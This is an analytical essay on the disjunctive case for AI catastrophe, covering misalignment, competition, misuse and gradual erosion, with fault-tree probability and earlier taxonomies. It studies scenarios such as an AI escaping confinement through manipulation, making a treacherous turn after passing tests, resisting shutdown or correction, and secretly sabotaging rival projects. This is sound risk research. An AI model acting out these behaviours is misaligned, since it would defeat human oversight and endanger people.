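# Many routes to AI catastrophe: the disjunctive case and how well it holds

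## What it means to say that AI catastrophe has many routes

Some researchers in computer science, philosophy and risk analysis think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe, possibly the end of humanity. They disagree about how it would happen. An AI system might pursue goals that nobody meant it to have. A person might use an obedient system to do enormous harm, competition between rival governments might lead to disaster, or people might hand over so much authority to machines that they could no longer take it back. Each of these is a *route*, meaning a distinct causal chain from advanced AI to catastrophe.

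The disjunctive case for AI risk holds that catastrophe is likely because any one of several things would bring it about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this kind of argument against the idea that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field) and rely on technical research to make it safe. They list five ways such AI could end in catastrophe, and point out that making AI systems act as their makers intend would eliminate only one of them. Whether arguments like this succeed depends on what counts as a catastrophe, how likely each route is, and how the routes relate to one another.

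### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophic risk as the chance of an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. By that standard, a large nuclear war would be a catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt within a century.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Its permanence distinguishes it from other enormous disasters. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished "endurable" risks, which victims can recover from or cope with, from "terminal" ones. His examples of a terminal outcome for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. The prison example shows why existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, since humanity could also survive but permanently lose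 the ability to shape its future.

Writers classify non-extinction catastrophes differently. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, distinguishes unrecoverable collapse, where civilisation is gone, from unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation is locked into a terrible form. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep collapse but replace dystopia with permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while people still live in material comfort. A comfortable but powerless humanity is clearly a catastrophe under their definition, but less clearly one under Ord's. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, assume for their model that losing control to a machine is not in itself catastrophic, though they note that this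 is contestable. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys a range of definitions, including some based on a loss of expected value and others on a loss of potential.

The definition of catastrophe affects which routes count and how likely each one is. A war between AI powers might have a fair chance of killing 100 million people but a far smaller chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects. Adding the first probability to the probability of extinction by other routes would mix two different outcomes in one total.

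### The four routes

1. *Misalignment.* An AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and gathers resources and influence because these help with almost any goal. If one such system, or many of them together, can outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it, humanity loses control for good.
2. *Competition among many AI systems and their owners.* The world is multipolar, meaning that it contains many powerful systems or owners and none of them dominates, and each cuts corners or escalates for fear of the others. The contest itself does the damage, for instance through a war to stop a rival from getting the strongest AI, even if every system obeys its owner.
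3. *Misuse.* The AI does what people ask, and what they ask for is terrible. A small group might make a lethal pathogen with its help, or a government with a decisive lead might use it to seize the world permanently.
4. *Gradual erosion.* AI takes over work, decisions and institutions step by step, because each handover looks sensible to whoever makes it, and no attack ever occurs. At some point the institutions stop depending on people, who then have no lever left with which to reverse the change.

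Dividing the routes into four is a convenience, and other papers divide them differently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes two key pathways, one covering both accidents and misuse and the other covering misaligned goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is about misalignment, but it lists misuse as a separate pathway and interactions between many agents as a third that some scholars propose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include separate entries for preventive war and for a series of AI-driven disruptions that wear down society until it collapses. Sienicki and Sienicki add organisational failure.

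The routes also overlap. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), notes that many misaligned systems of similar ability, competing and cooperating with one another, could disempower humans just as thoroughly as a single dominant one. That scenario fits under both the first route and the second, so anyone who combines their probabilities has to avoid counting it twice.

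### Chains of steps and sets of routes

Engineers have used fault trees for this kind of problem since the 1960s, when Bell Labs developed them. A fault tree puts the disaster at the top and the events that could lead to it underneath, joined by logical gates. In the standard definitions, given in *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023), the output event of an AND gate occurs only if all its input events occur, while that of an OR gate occurs if any one of them does. The first large-scale use of the method was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and used these to calculate the probability of the accident.

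Barrett and Baum applied the notation to AI. Their disaster is a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than humans in all respects, that gains the power to dominate the world and uses it catastrophically. Six conditions sit beneath it under AND gates:

- it is possible for AI to reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself;
- someone builds the initial system that does so;
- attempts to contain it fail;
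- human attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on the unsafe ones.

Take away any of the six and there is no catastrophe, at least not by this route.

An argument is *conjunctive* if its conclusion needs several steps to all hold. The conclusion can't be more likely than the least likely step, and is usually a good deal less likely. Suppose each of the six conditions has a 68% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.68 to the sixth power, or just under 10%, even though each step is more likely than not.

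The phrase "given that the ones before it hold" matters because a step's probability can change a lot once the earlier steps have happened. The *conditional probability* of B given A is how likely B is once we know that A has happened. For example, containment of a superintelligence might look 50% likely to fail from where things stand now, but 95% likely to fail if a careless developer has already built one. The probability of a chain is the product of these conditional probabilities. If the early steps make the later ones more likely, multiplying the unconditional probabilities instead makes the conclusion look less likely than it is.

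Routes go under an OR gate because any one of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe is therefore at least as likely as the most likely route, and usually more likely. Each route is a chain with AND gates inside it, and the OR gate joins these chains at the top. Someone can consistently think that a catastrophe is fairly likely even though every single route to it is improbable.

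### Four routes at 10% each

How much additional routes raise the probability of catastrophe depends on whether the routes are independent. Two routes are *independent* when learning that one has opened or closed doesn't change the probability that the other will open.

Suppose each of the four routes has a 10% chance of being open, meaning that it would end in existential catastrophe if nothing stopped it and no other route got there first. (The figure is there to make the arithmetic easy and is nobody's estimate.) Adding the four gives 40%, which is too high, because it counts the futures in which two or more routes are open more than once. The way round this is to work out the chance that all four stay shut. Each has a 90% chance of staying shut, and if they are independent the chance that all do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65.6%. The chance that at least one opens is what remains:

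$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34.4\%$$

So four fairly unlikely routes make for a chance of better than one in three.

Mutually exclusive routes are not independent, because learning that one is open tells you that the other is shut. Routes with different causes or premises are not necessarily independent either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their five risks independent because the risks rest on substantively different assumptions, so that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. That is a reasonable test of whether an objection to one route carries over to the others, but it is looser than the independence the arithmetic requires. They acknowledge in a footnote that the risks share the assumption that AI will become much more capable, which they take for granted because their opponents do. They also allow that some risks may be anti-correlated, since learning that a takeover by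 misaligned AI is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more probable. Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious. They treat their pathways as not mutually exclusive and do not assume that they are independent.

The chance that at least one route leads to catastrophe depends on how the routes are related. If two routes each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 19%. It falls to 15% if the second has a 50% chance once the first has happened, and rises to 20% if the two can never happen together. For at least one of all four routes, at 10% each, the chance can be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

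### Two meanings of "overdetermined"

People who find the disjunctive case convincing sometimes say that AI catastrophe is *overdetermined*, meaning that blocking any one route would not prevent it. Philosophers use the word in the theory of causation. Schaffer's *Overdetermining Causes* opens with the stock example, in which two rocks hit a window at the same moment and shatter it. Either rock would have broken the window alone.

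Suppose four children stand near a window, each holding a stone and each with a 10% chance of throwing it. A broken window would have four possible causes, and if the children decide independently, the chance of a break is 34.4%. But it would be odd to call the breakage overdetermined. Most likely nobody throws. If the window does break, there is an 85% chance that only one child threw, in which case taking away that child's stone would have saved it.

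So there are two claims here. One is that catastrophe has many possible causes, each of them perhaps unlikely. The other is that several causes are each so likely that blocking one changes little. The first does not imply the second, as the numbers for four independent and equally likely routes show:

| Chance of each route | Chance of catastrophe | Chance after blocking one route | Share of catastrophes with only one route open |
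|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.4% | 27.1% | 85% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 87.5% | 27% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.4% |

Completely solving one of the four problems removes about a fifth of the total risk in the top row, but lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point in the bottom row. Arguing only that there are four routes gives no reason to think that the world is like the bottom row. People often conclude that work on a single route is close to pointless, which would follow only if it were.

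The routes need not be equally likely either. One route at 30% and three at 2% each give a total risk of about 34.1%, nearly the same as four routes at 10% each. Both cases have four routes, but in the first, nearly all the danger comes from one of them, and blocking it cuts the total to 5.9%.

However, an outcome can be improbable and still overdetermined in the strict sense, if the same circumstances open every route at once. Suppose the four children always act together, so that 10% of the time they all throw and otherwise none does. The window then has only a 10% chance of breaking, but disarming one child wouldn't lower that chance, because the other three would still throw. To know what blocking one route would achieve, we need to know both how probable the routes are and how they depend on each other, and we can't work out either from the number of routes alone.

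### Why the form of the argument settles nothing

AI catastrophe need not be purely an AND or purely an OR of conditions. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* compares two well-known models. Carlsmith's model of catastrophe from power-seeking AI has six conditions, all of which must hold. Nate Soares, who thinks catastrophe very likely, uses a model in which any one of several conditions is enough. The entry adds that both models are simplifications, since a real disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is.

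A more basic problem than simplification is that anyone can rewrite any event as either an OR or an AND. If catastrophe happens when at least one route is open (an OR), survival requires every route to be shut (an AND). *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead describes four layers of protection, any one of which would save humanity, so survival is the OR and catastrophe requires all four layers to fail. Neither form is inherently more pessimistic. Even when catastrophe requires four failures, its probability is 92% if each layer independently has a 98% chance of failing.

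The number of steps or routes in an argument also depends on how finely one divides them. Splitting existential catastrophes into those before 2050 and those in 2050 or later turns one route into two without adding any danger. A single likely step can likewise be split into ten smaller ones. If each has a 99% chance of holding given the ones before it, all ten hold about 90% of the time, so a long chain of steps can still have a probable conclusion. Ten routes at 0.1% each add up to at most 1%, so having many routes does not by itself make catastrophe likely.

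The probabilities of the routes matter most, and there are few good ways to estimate them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, finds that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative and that methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios, or for comparing their importance, are limited. Barrett and Baum use only true and false values in their tree, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate any probability of extinction. Jackson and colleagues explain that the difficulty arises partly because classical methods assume that one can identify the ways a system might fail in advance, which is reasonable for a reactor but not for AI in an open-ended environment.

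If the numbers they include are right, disjunctive models tend to understate the danger because analysts can leave out routes, while conjunctive models tend to overstate it because analysts can leave out necessary steps. This is roughly the opposite of the reputation each has.

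## Early lists of routes, 2015 to 2020

Much of the early discussion of AI catastrophe concerned a single scenario, in which a research group builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself until it is superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. Every step has to happen, so a critic only has to cast doubt on one. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Kaj Sotala concedes that critics are right to call this scenario very specific and full of burdensome details, but he replies that it is only one of many. Between 2015 and 2020, he and several other writers tried to list the rest.

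### Eight ways for an AI to become dangerous

Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asked how an AI comes to be dangerous in the first place. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thought this was the first systematic attempt at an answer. He sorted cases by whether the AI became dangerous before or after its makers deployed it, and by what made it so. The cause could be a deliberate act, a design mistake, something in the surroundings, or the system's own changes to itself. This gives eight cells, shown here with some of his examples:

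| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | An insider sabotages the software | Designers give it goals that clash with human values | Researchers extract it from an alien radio signal | It improves itself and starts to pursue its own goals |
| **After deployment** | A hacker flips a sign, and a system meant to cure cancer tries to cause it | It misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips the bit that keeps it friendly | It passes every test for years while waiting to take over |

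Yampolskiy thinks the film scenario in which an AI becomes self-aware and rebels is probably the least likely. He worries most about AI that somebody makes malevolent on purpose, because a malicious designer can build in every fault that others would introduce by accident. He also notes that a common sceptical objection, that the supposed dangers of AI are side effects of particular designs and may never appear in real systems, could hold for accidents but not for a system designed to kill. This is a small example of the disjunctive argument, since an objection that works against one route does not rule out another.

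His ranking of the routes is less convincing. A malicious designer could combine every fault, which shows how bad deliberate malevolence might be but gives little evidence of how likely it is. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) he repeats that deliberate acts, engineering mistakes and the environment are all much more likely causes than self-aware rebellion. Yet his environmental examples include alien signals and cosmic rays that flip a bit, and he calls the bit flip statistically highly unlikely.

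The grid is better read as a list of possible paths. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes it as an attempt to cover every path, regardless of likelihood or severity. It was still in use in 2024, when *The AI risk repository* took it as the starting point for classifying the causes of AI risk, partly because it was simple and comprehensive.

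The grid goes only as far as the AI becoming dangerous. That isn't enough for a catastrophe, because an AI with terrible goals does no harm if it runs on a disconnected computer that everyone ignores.

### How a dangerous AI gets power and freedom

In April 2016 Sotala published a series of blog posts about those further steps. He opened *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) by describing critics who say the case for AI risk relies on a series of events that must all occur. He then looked for alternatives to each event in turn.

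One event is that an AI gains enough power to threaten humanity. Sotala describes four ways for this to happen:

- *Hardware overhang.* Computers outstrip the human brain before anyone knows how to make good use of them. When somebody finds the right algorithm, there is already enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of AIs.
- *Speed explosion.* AIs design faster hardware and then run on it, so each generation arrives sooner than the last.
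- *Intelligence explosion.* An AI designs a smarter AI, which designs one that is smarter still.
- *Gradual shift.* People automate one task after another because machines are cheaper or better, until AI systems run large parts of society.

Sotala stresses that these are not mutually exclusive. Spare hardware might help start a speed explosion, faster AIs might then design smarter ones, and an AI that had gained power gradually might still make a sudden leap. So it would be wrong to add the four probabilities or treat them as independent.

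Another event is that the AI becomes able to act on its own. One precaution is to keep it "boxed", with no way to affect the world except through its keepers. In the second post of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala gives three ways this could fail. The AI might escape by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness. People might let it out. Or it might stay in the box but still control decisions, because its advice has been good for so long that nobody dares to overrule it.

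Sotala has the most to say about people letting an AI out of confinement. A company might release its AI because its competitors have released theirs. Sotala cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch, as a sign that firms will accept large risks of malfunction if the possible profit is large enough. Others might think it wrong to confine an AI, or believe that theirs is safe. Someone who is dying or losing a war might release a dangerous AI because even a small chance of being saved is better than near-certain death. Sotala's later book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), adds criminals and terrorists to the list of people who might release one. Even a box that no AI could escape would not stop people from letting it out for these reasons.

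In the third post, *AI risk model* (2016), Sotala drops the assumption that there is only one AI. There might be several with the same goals, though whether they are many AIs or one AI with many parts is partly a matter of degree. Rival groups might also build AIs with different goals. He thinks rivalry makes things worse, because a careful developer may never get to deploy its system if a careless one can dominate by moving first, and because more projects make a containment failure more likely.

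### Early objections

Readers raised several objections in the comments. One proposed keeping humans at the points where AI systems connect to one another, and building intelligence without agency. Sotala replied that competitors with more autonomous systems would outperform anyone slowed down by humans. The reader answered that organisations keep people in the loop because they need their systems to serve the organisation's aims, and that the law could require it, as with autopilots. Regulation could plausibly keep humans in place if they reduce performance only slightly, but if they reduce it greatly, the pressure to remove them will be hard to resist.

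A second dispute was about whether having many AIs would protect people. Some hope that humanity could play rival AIs off against each other, but Sotala thinks people could be caught in the crossfire. A commenter agreed and added that the extra AIs might have worse values than the first. The commenter argued that people favour checks and balances because power corrupts humans, but it needn't corrupt an AI. Another replied that a single all-powerful AI would still be dangerous, because its makers would have to solve a very difficult problem exactly right the first time, and an AI that started with the wrong goals would be a disaster even if power didn't corrupt it.

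Another critic complained that Sotala had left out many conditions that an escape depends on. An AI trying to escape might crash, corrupt its own memory or suffer some other ordinary software failure. Either the first attempt must avoid all such failures, which takes a long chain of conditions, or the operators must simply fix the AI and turn it back on, an assumption the critic dismissed. This is a good objection to the escape route, but it is much weaker if many AIs might try or if somebody releases one deliberately, because then no single attempt has to go smoothly.

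### Decisive and major strategic advantage

In the book chapter, Sotala also questions how much power an AI needs. Bostrom had used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for technological and other advantages large enough to let an AI dominate the world completely. In the classic story, the AI cooperates until it has such an advantage and then strikes, a move known as the *treacherous turn*. Sotala adds the term *major strategic advantage* for advantages large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Here a catastrophe means serious damage on a global scale with at least ten million deaths, a tenth of the death toll that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use.

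Sotala points out that an AI with rivals may do better to act before it has a decisive advantage. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an AI has a 5% chance of taking over if it acts now and a 20% chance if it prepares for another year, but that there is a 90% chance a rival will act first during that year and stop it from taking over. Waiting then gives it a 20% × 10% = 2% chance, so it does better to act now, even with a 95% chance of failing. A failed attempt could still kill millions of people.

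A disaster of this size need not be existential, but Sotala suggests that it could lead to an existential one by weakening institutions and making it harder to coordinate against the next AI that gets out of control. It might also frighten governments into much stricter controls, so it could either raise or lower later risk.

An AI could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. It needs only what Sotala calls *crucial capabilities*, such as skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. How much skill is enough depends on how good the world's defences are. An AI could be mediocre in most dimensions of intelligence and still be deadly in one, which answers the criticism that no AI will be superhuman in all of them.

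Sotala combines these options into example scenarios:

| Scenario | Advantage | When the AI turns on people | Source of power | Autonomy | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic takeover | Decisive | Once highly capable | Intelligence explosion | Escapes | One |
| Gradual takeover | Major | Once highly capable | Gradual shift | Released for profit | Many |
| Wars of desperate AIs | Major | While still weak | Crucial capabilities | Escape | Many |
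| Corporate adviser | Decisive | Once highly capable | Crucial capabilities | Confined, but in control | One |

In the last of these, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI and becomes too powerful for society to stop, while code the AI wrote secretly sabotages everyone else's AI projects.

Sotala says that people need to deal with all of the pathways, which is too strong for this structure. An AI needs both power and autonomy, and it could get each in any of several ways, so closing off every way of getting one of them would be enough. Having alternatives does make each step more likely. If there were only one way to gain power and one way to gain autonomy, each with a 10% chance, an AI would get both 1% of the time, treating the two steps as independent. If there were four independent ways of gaining each, again at 10%, each step would have a 34.4% chance, and an AI would get both about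 11.8% of the time.

Counting combinations is much less informative. Sotala's table has two levels of advantage, nine sources of power, nine ways to gain autonomy and two options for the number of AIs, which makes 324 combinations before considering when the AI turns on people. These are not separate dangers, because nearly all of them involve an AI that stops cooperating with humans. A reliable way of giving AI systems the right goals would therefore remove most of the danger from nearly all of them. In terms of the four routes, Sotala mostly shows that misalignment could lead to catastrophe in many ways.

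### Catastrophe without a superintelligence

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger cover more of the other routes in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They sort several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and which agent is responsible. The agent may be a careless programmer, a terrorist, a company taking risks for profit, the AI itself, or several parties in an arms race. The AI's power roughly indicates how much time there is to prepare, and the responsible agent indicates whom prevention should target. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as catastrophe, a stricter threshold than Sotala's.

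Turchin and Denkenberger's scenarios start with narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task. A terrorist might use it to design many dangerous viruses and release them together. A computer virus that writes convincing phishing emails might spread to cars, power stations and robots. They think extinction would require attacks in many such domains at once, or a virus able to infect almost every computer. Aligning advanced AI does not solve these problems, because the harmful goals are the attacker's. Their scenarios for the most advanced AI include one that takes over the world and then breaks down, along with all the infrastructure it runs, and two benevolent AIs that go to war over what is good for humanity.

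They also give a reason to expect several AIs at once. They guess that about 100 teams are trying to build AGI and will succeed at evenly spaced times within two years of each other, or about one every seven days. If an AI needs longer than that to gain a decisive advantage, several will be improving themselves at the same time. But this depends heavily on the guessed number of teams, since ten teams would succeed about ten weeks apart.

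Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no single solution can cover all the risks of AI, partly because they include the *absence* of AI as a category of risk, where humanity fails to build a superintelligence in time to prevent, say, an engineered pandemic. A permanent ban on advanced AI would not help with that, but such a failure isn't a route from advanced AI to catastrophe. Without this category, the claim that nothing could block every route is harder to defend, though the scenarios that need only narrow AI would still be possible under a ban on anything more advanced.

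### A list meant to be complete

Wei Dai posted *The main sources of AI risk* (Dai and Kokotajlo, 2019) on the AI Alignment Forum in March 2019, with 26 entries. He wanted the list to be complete enough that, if nothing on it happened, people could say they had mostly eliminated existential risk from AI, as far as anyone could tell. Daniel Kokotajlo took over the updates, and by the end of 2020 the list had 33 entries.

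Several entries describe catastrophes in which nobody is malicious and the AI does what people want. People in full control of their AI might permanently fix their current values in place before thinking them through, or cause an ethical disaster, such as suffering on an enormous scale, before they are wise enough to recognise it. An entry from October 2020 describes persuasion tools that damage society's ability to reason, leading to some other disaster.

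Dai acknowledged that the list was not fully disjunctive, since some entries are causes or subcategories of others. For example, it includes both too little time for safety research and the poor global coordination that leads to it. In the comments on *The main sources of AI risk*, Kokotajlo hoped for a version with properly separate entries, and later suggested that a giant Venn diagram might work better than a list. A reader built a prototype website but wasn't sure how to represent the connections between risks.

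One commenter argued that a single technical problem lies behind much of the danger. In the commenter's example, an indestructible box displays the true amount of good in the world as a number, and nobody knows how to build an agent that would increase the number by doing good instead of seizing power and tampering with the camera that reads it. If the commenter is right, several entries on the list are symptoms of one unsolved problem, and counting them is a poor way to judge how hard it would be to make AI safe.

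Another commenter wanted to add "something we haven't thought of". A reply suggested that the best defence against unknown routes is to look for simple measures that deal with several known ones, because a separate fix for each would be like a statistical model that overfits its data and fails on new cases. The example given was an AI that inspects code for possible harm before running it. Someone else objected that a thorough enough inspection might be as dangerous as running the code. The example may fail, but the suggestion is good, and it's in some tension with the idea that a long list of routes calls for a long list of solutions. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) looks for safeguards against each pathway in several such taxonomies and finds that some safeguards recur across pathways.

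None of these lists gives probabilities. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probability of each risk to future work, and Sotala leaves the plausibility of each scenario to be evaluated. So the lists are good evidence against the view that a reliable box, or the absence of superintelligence, would be enough to make AI safe. They are weak evidence for Soares's further claim, in the title of a 2022 post cited by *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, that scenarios of ruin are "likely (and disjunctive)".

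## The view that any of four routes is enough

People who find the disjunctive case convincing usually believe that each of the four routes could end in existential catastrophe even if the other three were closed. This matters because a second route adds little to the danger if it can only do damage through the first. If misuse could cause a catastrophe only by setting loose a misaligned AI, for example, solving misalignment would deal with both.

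To test this view, we can suppose that three of the routes are closed and ask whether the fourth could still lead to existential catastrophe. If it could, that route is *sufficient*, even if it is unlikely to lead there. Closing misalignment means that every AI system does what its owner intends. Closing competition means that nobody has to hurry or cut corners for fear of a rival. Closing misuse means that nobody who controls powerful AI wants to destroy or dominate other people. Closing gradual erosion means that people go on running their economies and governments.

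### Lists that include several routes

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI. On 26 January 2026 he published a long essay on its dangers, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027. All of them are more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and they think ten times as fast as everyone else. He lists what a national security adviser should worry about:

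1. The country might have hostile goals of its own and dominate the world.
2. It might follow instructions, and terrorists might use it to cause destruction.
3. A dictator or a rogue company might control it and use it to seize power.
4. It might be peaceful but cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth to an extreme degree.
5. It might change the world so fast that the changes themselves are destabilising.

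Amodei sets aside earlier worries as he goes through his list. The second and third risks assume that the AI obeys, and the fourth assumes that none of the first three has happened. This comes close to testing whether each risk would be enough on its own, but he doesn't claim that every one would be an existential catastrophe. He also thinks that humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully and that the belief in inevitable doom is false. So someone can accept several routes and remain fairly optimistic.

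*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) has four categories and, unlike Amodei's list, gives competition its own. In *malicious use*, people cause harm on purpose. In an *AI race*, competition pushes people to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it. *Organizational risks* are accidents like Chernobyl or the loss of the Challenger space shuttle. *Rogue AIs* are systems that escape human control. Much of what other writers call gradual erosion, such as mass unemployment and dependence on AI, comes under the race. An organisational accident usually leads to catastrophe through one of the other routes, since a stolen or leaked AI still has to do harm, either by acting on its own or by serving whoever has it.

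Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* starts from a survey that gives some evidence of how researchers weigh the routes. The median answers put about 40% of the probability on war, misuse and "other" scenarios, and the rest on scenarios in which AI takes over. The researchers had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 out of 7.

Martin then rated scenarios in which AI does not turn on its operators, first for how plausible they are and then for how likely they would be to end in existential catastrophe if they happened:

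| Kind of scenario | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High |
| Totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay of society | High | Moderate to low |

Martin acknowledges that these ratings are intuitions, but no row scores high in both columns. This suggests that it's easier to find routes that are plausible or sufficient than routes that are both.

### Misalignment

Suppose that one careful company has the only advanced AI, its customers are honest, and people still run their own governments. Any remaining danger comes from the AI itself. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the usual argument in five steps:

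1. People can't specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then discovered that this included his food.
2. Whatever its goal, the AI will probably try to preserve itself and become more capable, as well as gather resources. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*.
3. The AI becomes far more intelligent than people, perhaps by repeatedly improving itself.
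4. People notice that it isn't doing what they meant, and try to switch it off or change its goals. It resists, because otherwise it would fail to achieve the goal it has now.
5. It is much better than they are at planning and persuasion, so it wins.

On this view, a catastrophe doesn't require malice from anyone, including the AI. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares this to how humans have wiped out many other species simply because it was convenient.

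Amodei thinks that people who are sure of this argument have mistaken a vague idea about incentives for a proof. The argument assumes that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that its models are psychologically complicated and pick up many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. He prefers a more modest argument. AI models develop many kinds of strange behaviour for many reasons. Some of it will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. An AI might decide that it is in a video game which it wins by eliminating every other player, or that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. No particular story has to be right, as long as a highly capable AI could end up with some motivation of this kind and people couldn't reliably control it.

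This version needs much less theory but supports a weaker conclusion. It gives good reason to think misalignment could happen, but little idea of how often it would.

Some readers thought that Amodei had conceded too much. In the comments on *The Adolescence of Technology* at LessWrong, an online forum, one reader argued that an AI that never develops any form of power-seeking won't be powerful enough to do what its makers want, and that even if somebody builds a powerful AI without it, somebody else can build a stronger one that has it. Another reader replied that a programming AI might know that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing the program, and still just write the program, because its training shaped it to think about code.

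The disagreement is about whether very capable AI must choose its actions by working out what would best achieve a goal, or can rely mostly on trained habits. The argument that somebody else would build a stronger AI relies on competition, so it doesn't help show that misalignment alone is enough. A developer with no rivals could settle for the weaker and safer system.

That developer could also decline to build AI with goals of its own, give it little power, and switch it off at the first sign of trouble. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, responds to all three. People will build AI agents because doing so is profitable and intellectually satisfying. They have given machines enormous power before, as with the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, which was designed to launch a nuclear strike automatically if the leadership was dead. And it is hard to switch off something a whole society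 depends on, such as Facebook.

Nielsen's first two answers are weaker without competition. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand because it had an enemy, and profit is a more urgent motive for a company that could lose its customers to rivals. But a developer could still make an honest mistake. Amodei notes that AI models behave differently in different circumstances, so a dangerous tendency might not appear in testing or small-scale use. A careful developer might try every test it can think of, find nothing wrong, and let its AI run half the economy before the problem appears. Misalignment can therefore be enough on its own, but only if careful people miss the fault and the AI can defeat them once they find it.

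### Competition

Now suppose that all AI systems obey their owners, and that none of the owners wants a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition could still push them into deploying AI in ways that are in nobody's interest. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has written about outcomes like this as *multipolar failure*. A military version would go roughly as follows:

1. Several governments have powerful AI, and none of them is dominant.
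2. AI makes military decisions faster than people can, so keeping people involved is a disadvantage.
3. Each government hands over more decisions because it is afraid that its rivals will.
4. An accident or a false alarm sets off a response, and the automated systems on each side react to one another before anyone can intervene.
5. The war that follows does damage from which humanity never recovers.

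The third step may seem odd, since the governments can all see where this is heading. A small example with invented numbers shows how it could happen. Two rival states each decide whether to keep a human check on their automated weapons. A state scores 50 if the two remain evenly matched, 90 if it gains the upper hand, 10 if its rival does, and 0 if an accidental war destroys them both. A state gains the upper hand if it removes its check while its rival keeps one. But each state that removes its check adds 5 percentage points to the chance of the accidental war. The average score for a state is then:

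| | Rival keeps its check | Rival removes its check |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps its check** | 50 | 9.5 |
| **State removes its check** | 85.5 | 45 |

The 85.5, for instance, comes from a 95% chance of scoring 90. Whatever the rival does, a state does better by removing its check. So both remove their checks and face a 10% chance of destruction, and each ends up with 45 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had kept them.

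This result depends on how much worse destruction is than defeat. If destruction scored less than −710, each state would do better to keep its check, whatever its rival did. The drop from defeat to destruction would then be more than 18 times the drop from being evenly matched to being defeated. So a race like this happens only if leaders think defeat is comparably bad to destruction or underestimate the chance of an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that leaders may risk extinction to avoid defeat.

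The main objection is that people have faced similar problems before and survived. Rivals can make agreements, and Nielsen points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. But Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this more to luck than wisdom. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine had a nuclear torpedo and no radio contact, and its captain and political officer both agreed to fire. That would have been enough on any other submarine in the area, but Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

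Arkhipov's role is a good reason to worry about automation, because a faster system would have no one in his position who could refuse. It's also a reason governments might agree to keep people in charge of certain weapons. Such an agreement would be harder to check than a limit on missiles, since satellites can photograph a missile silo but not a software setting.

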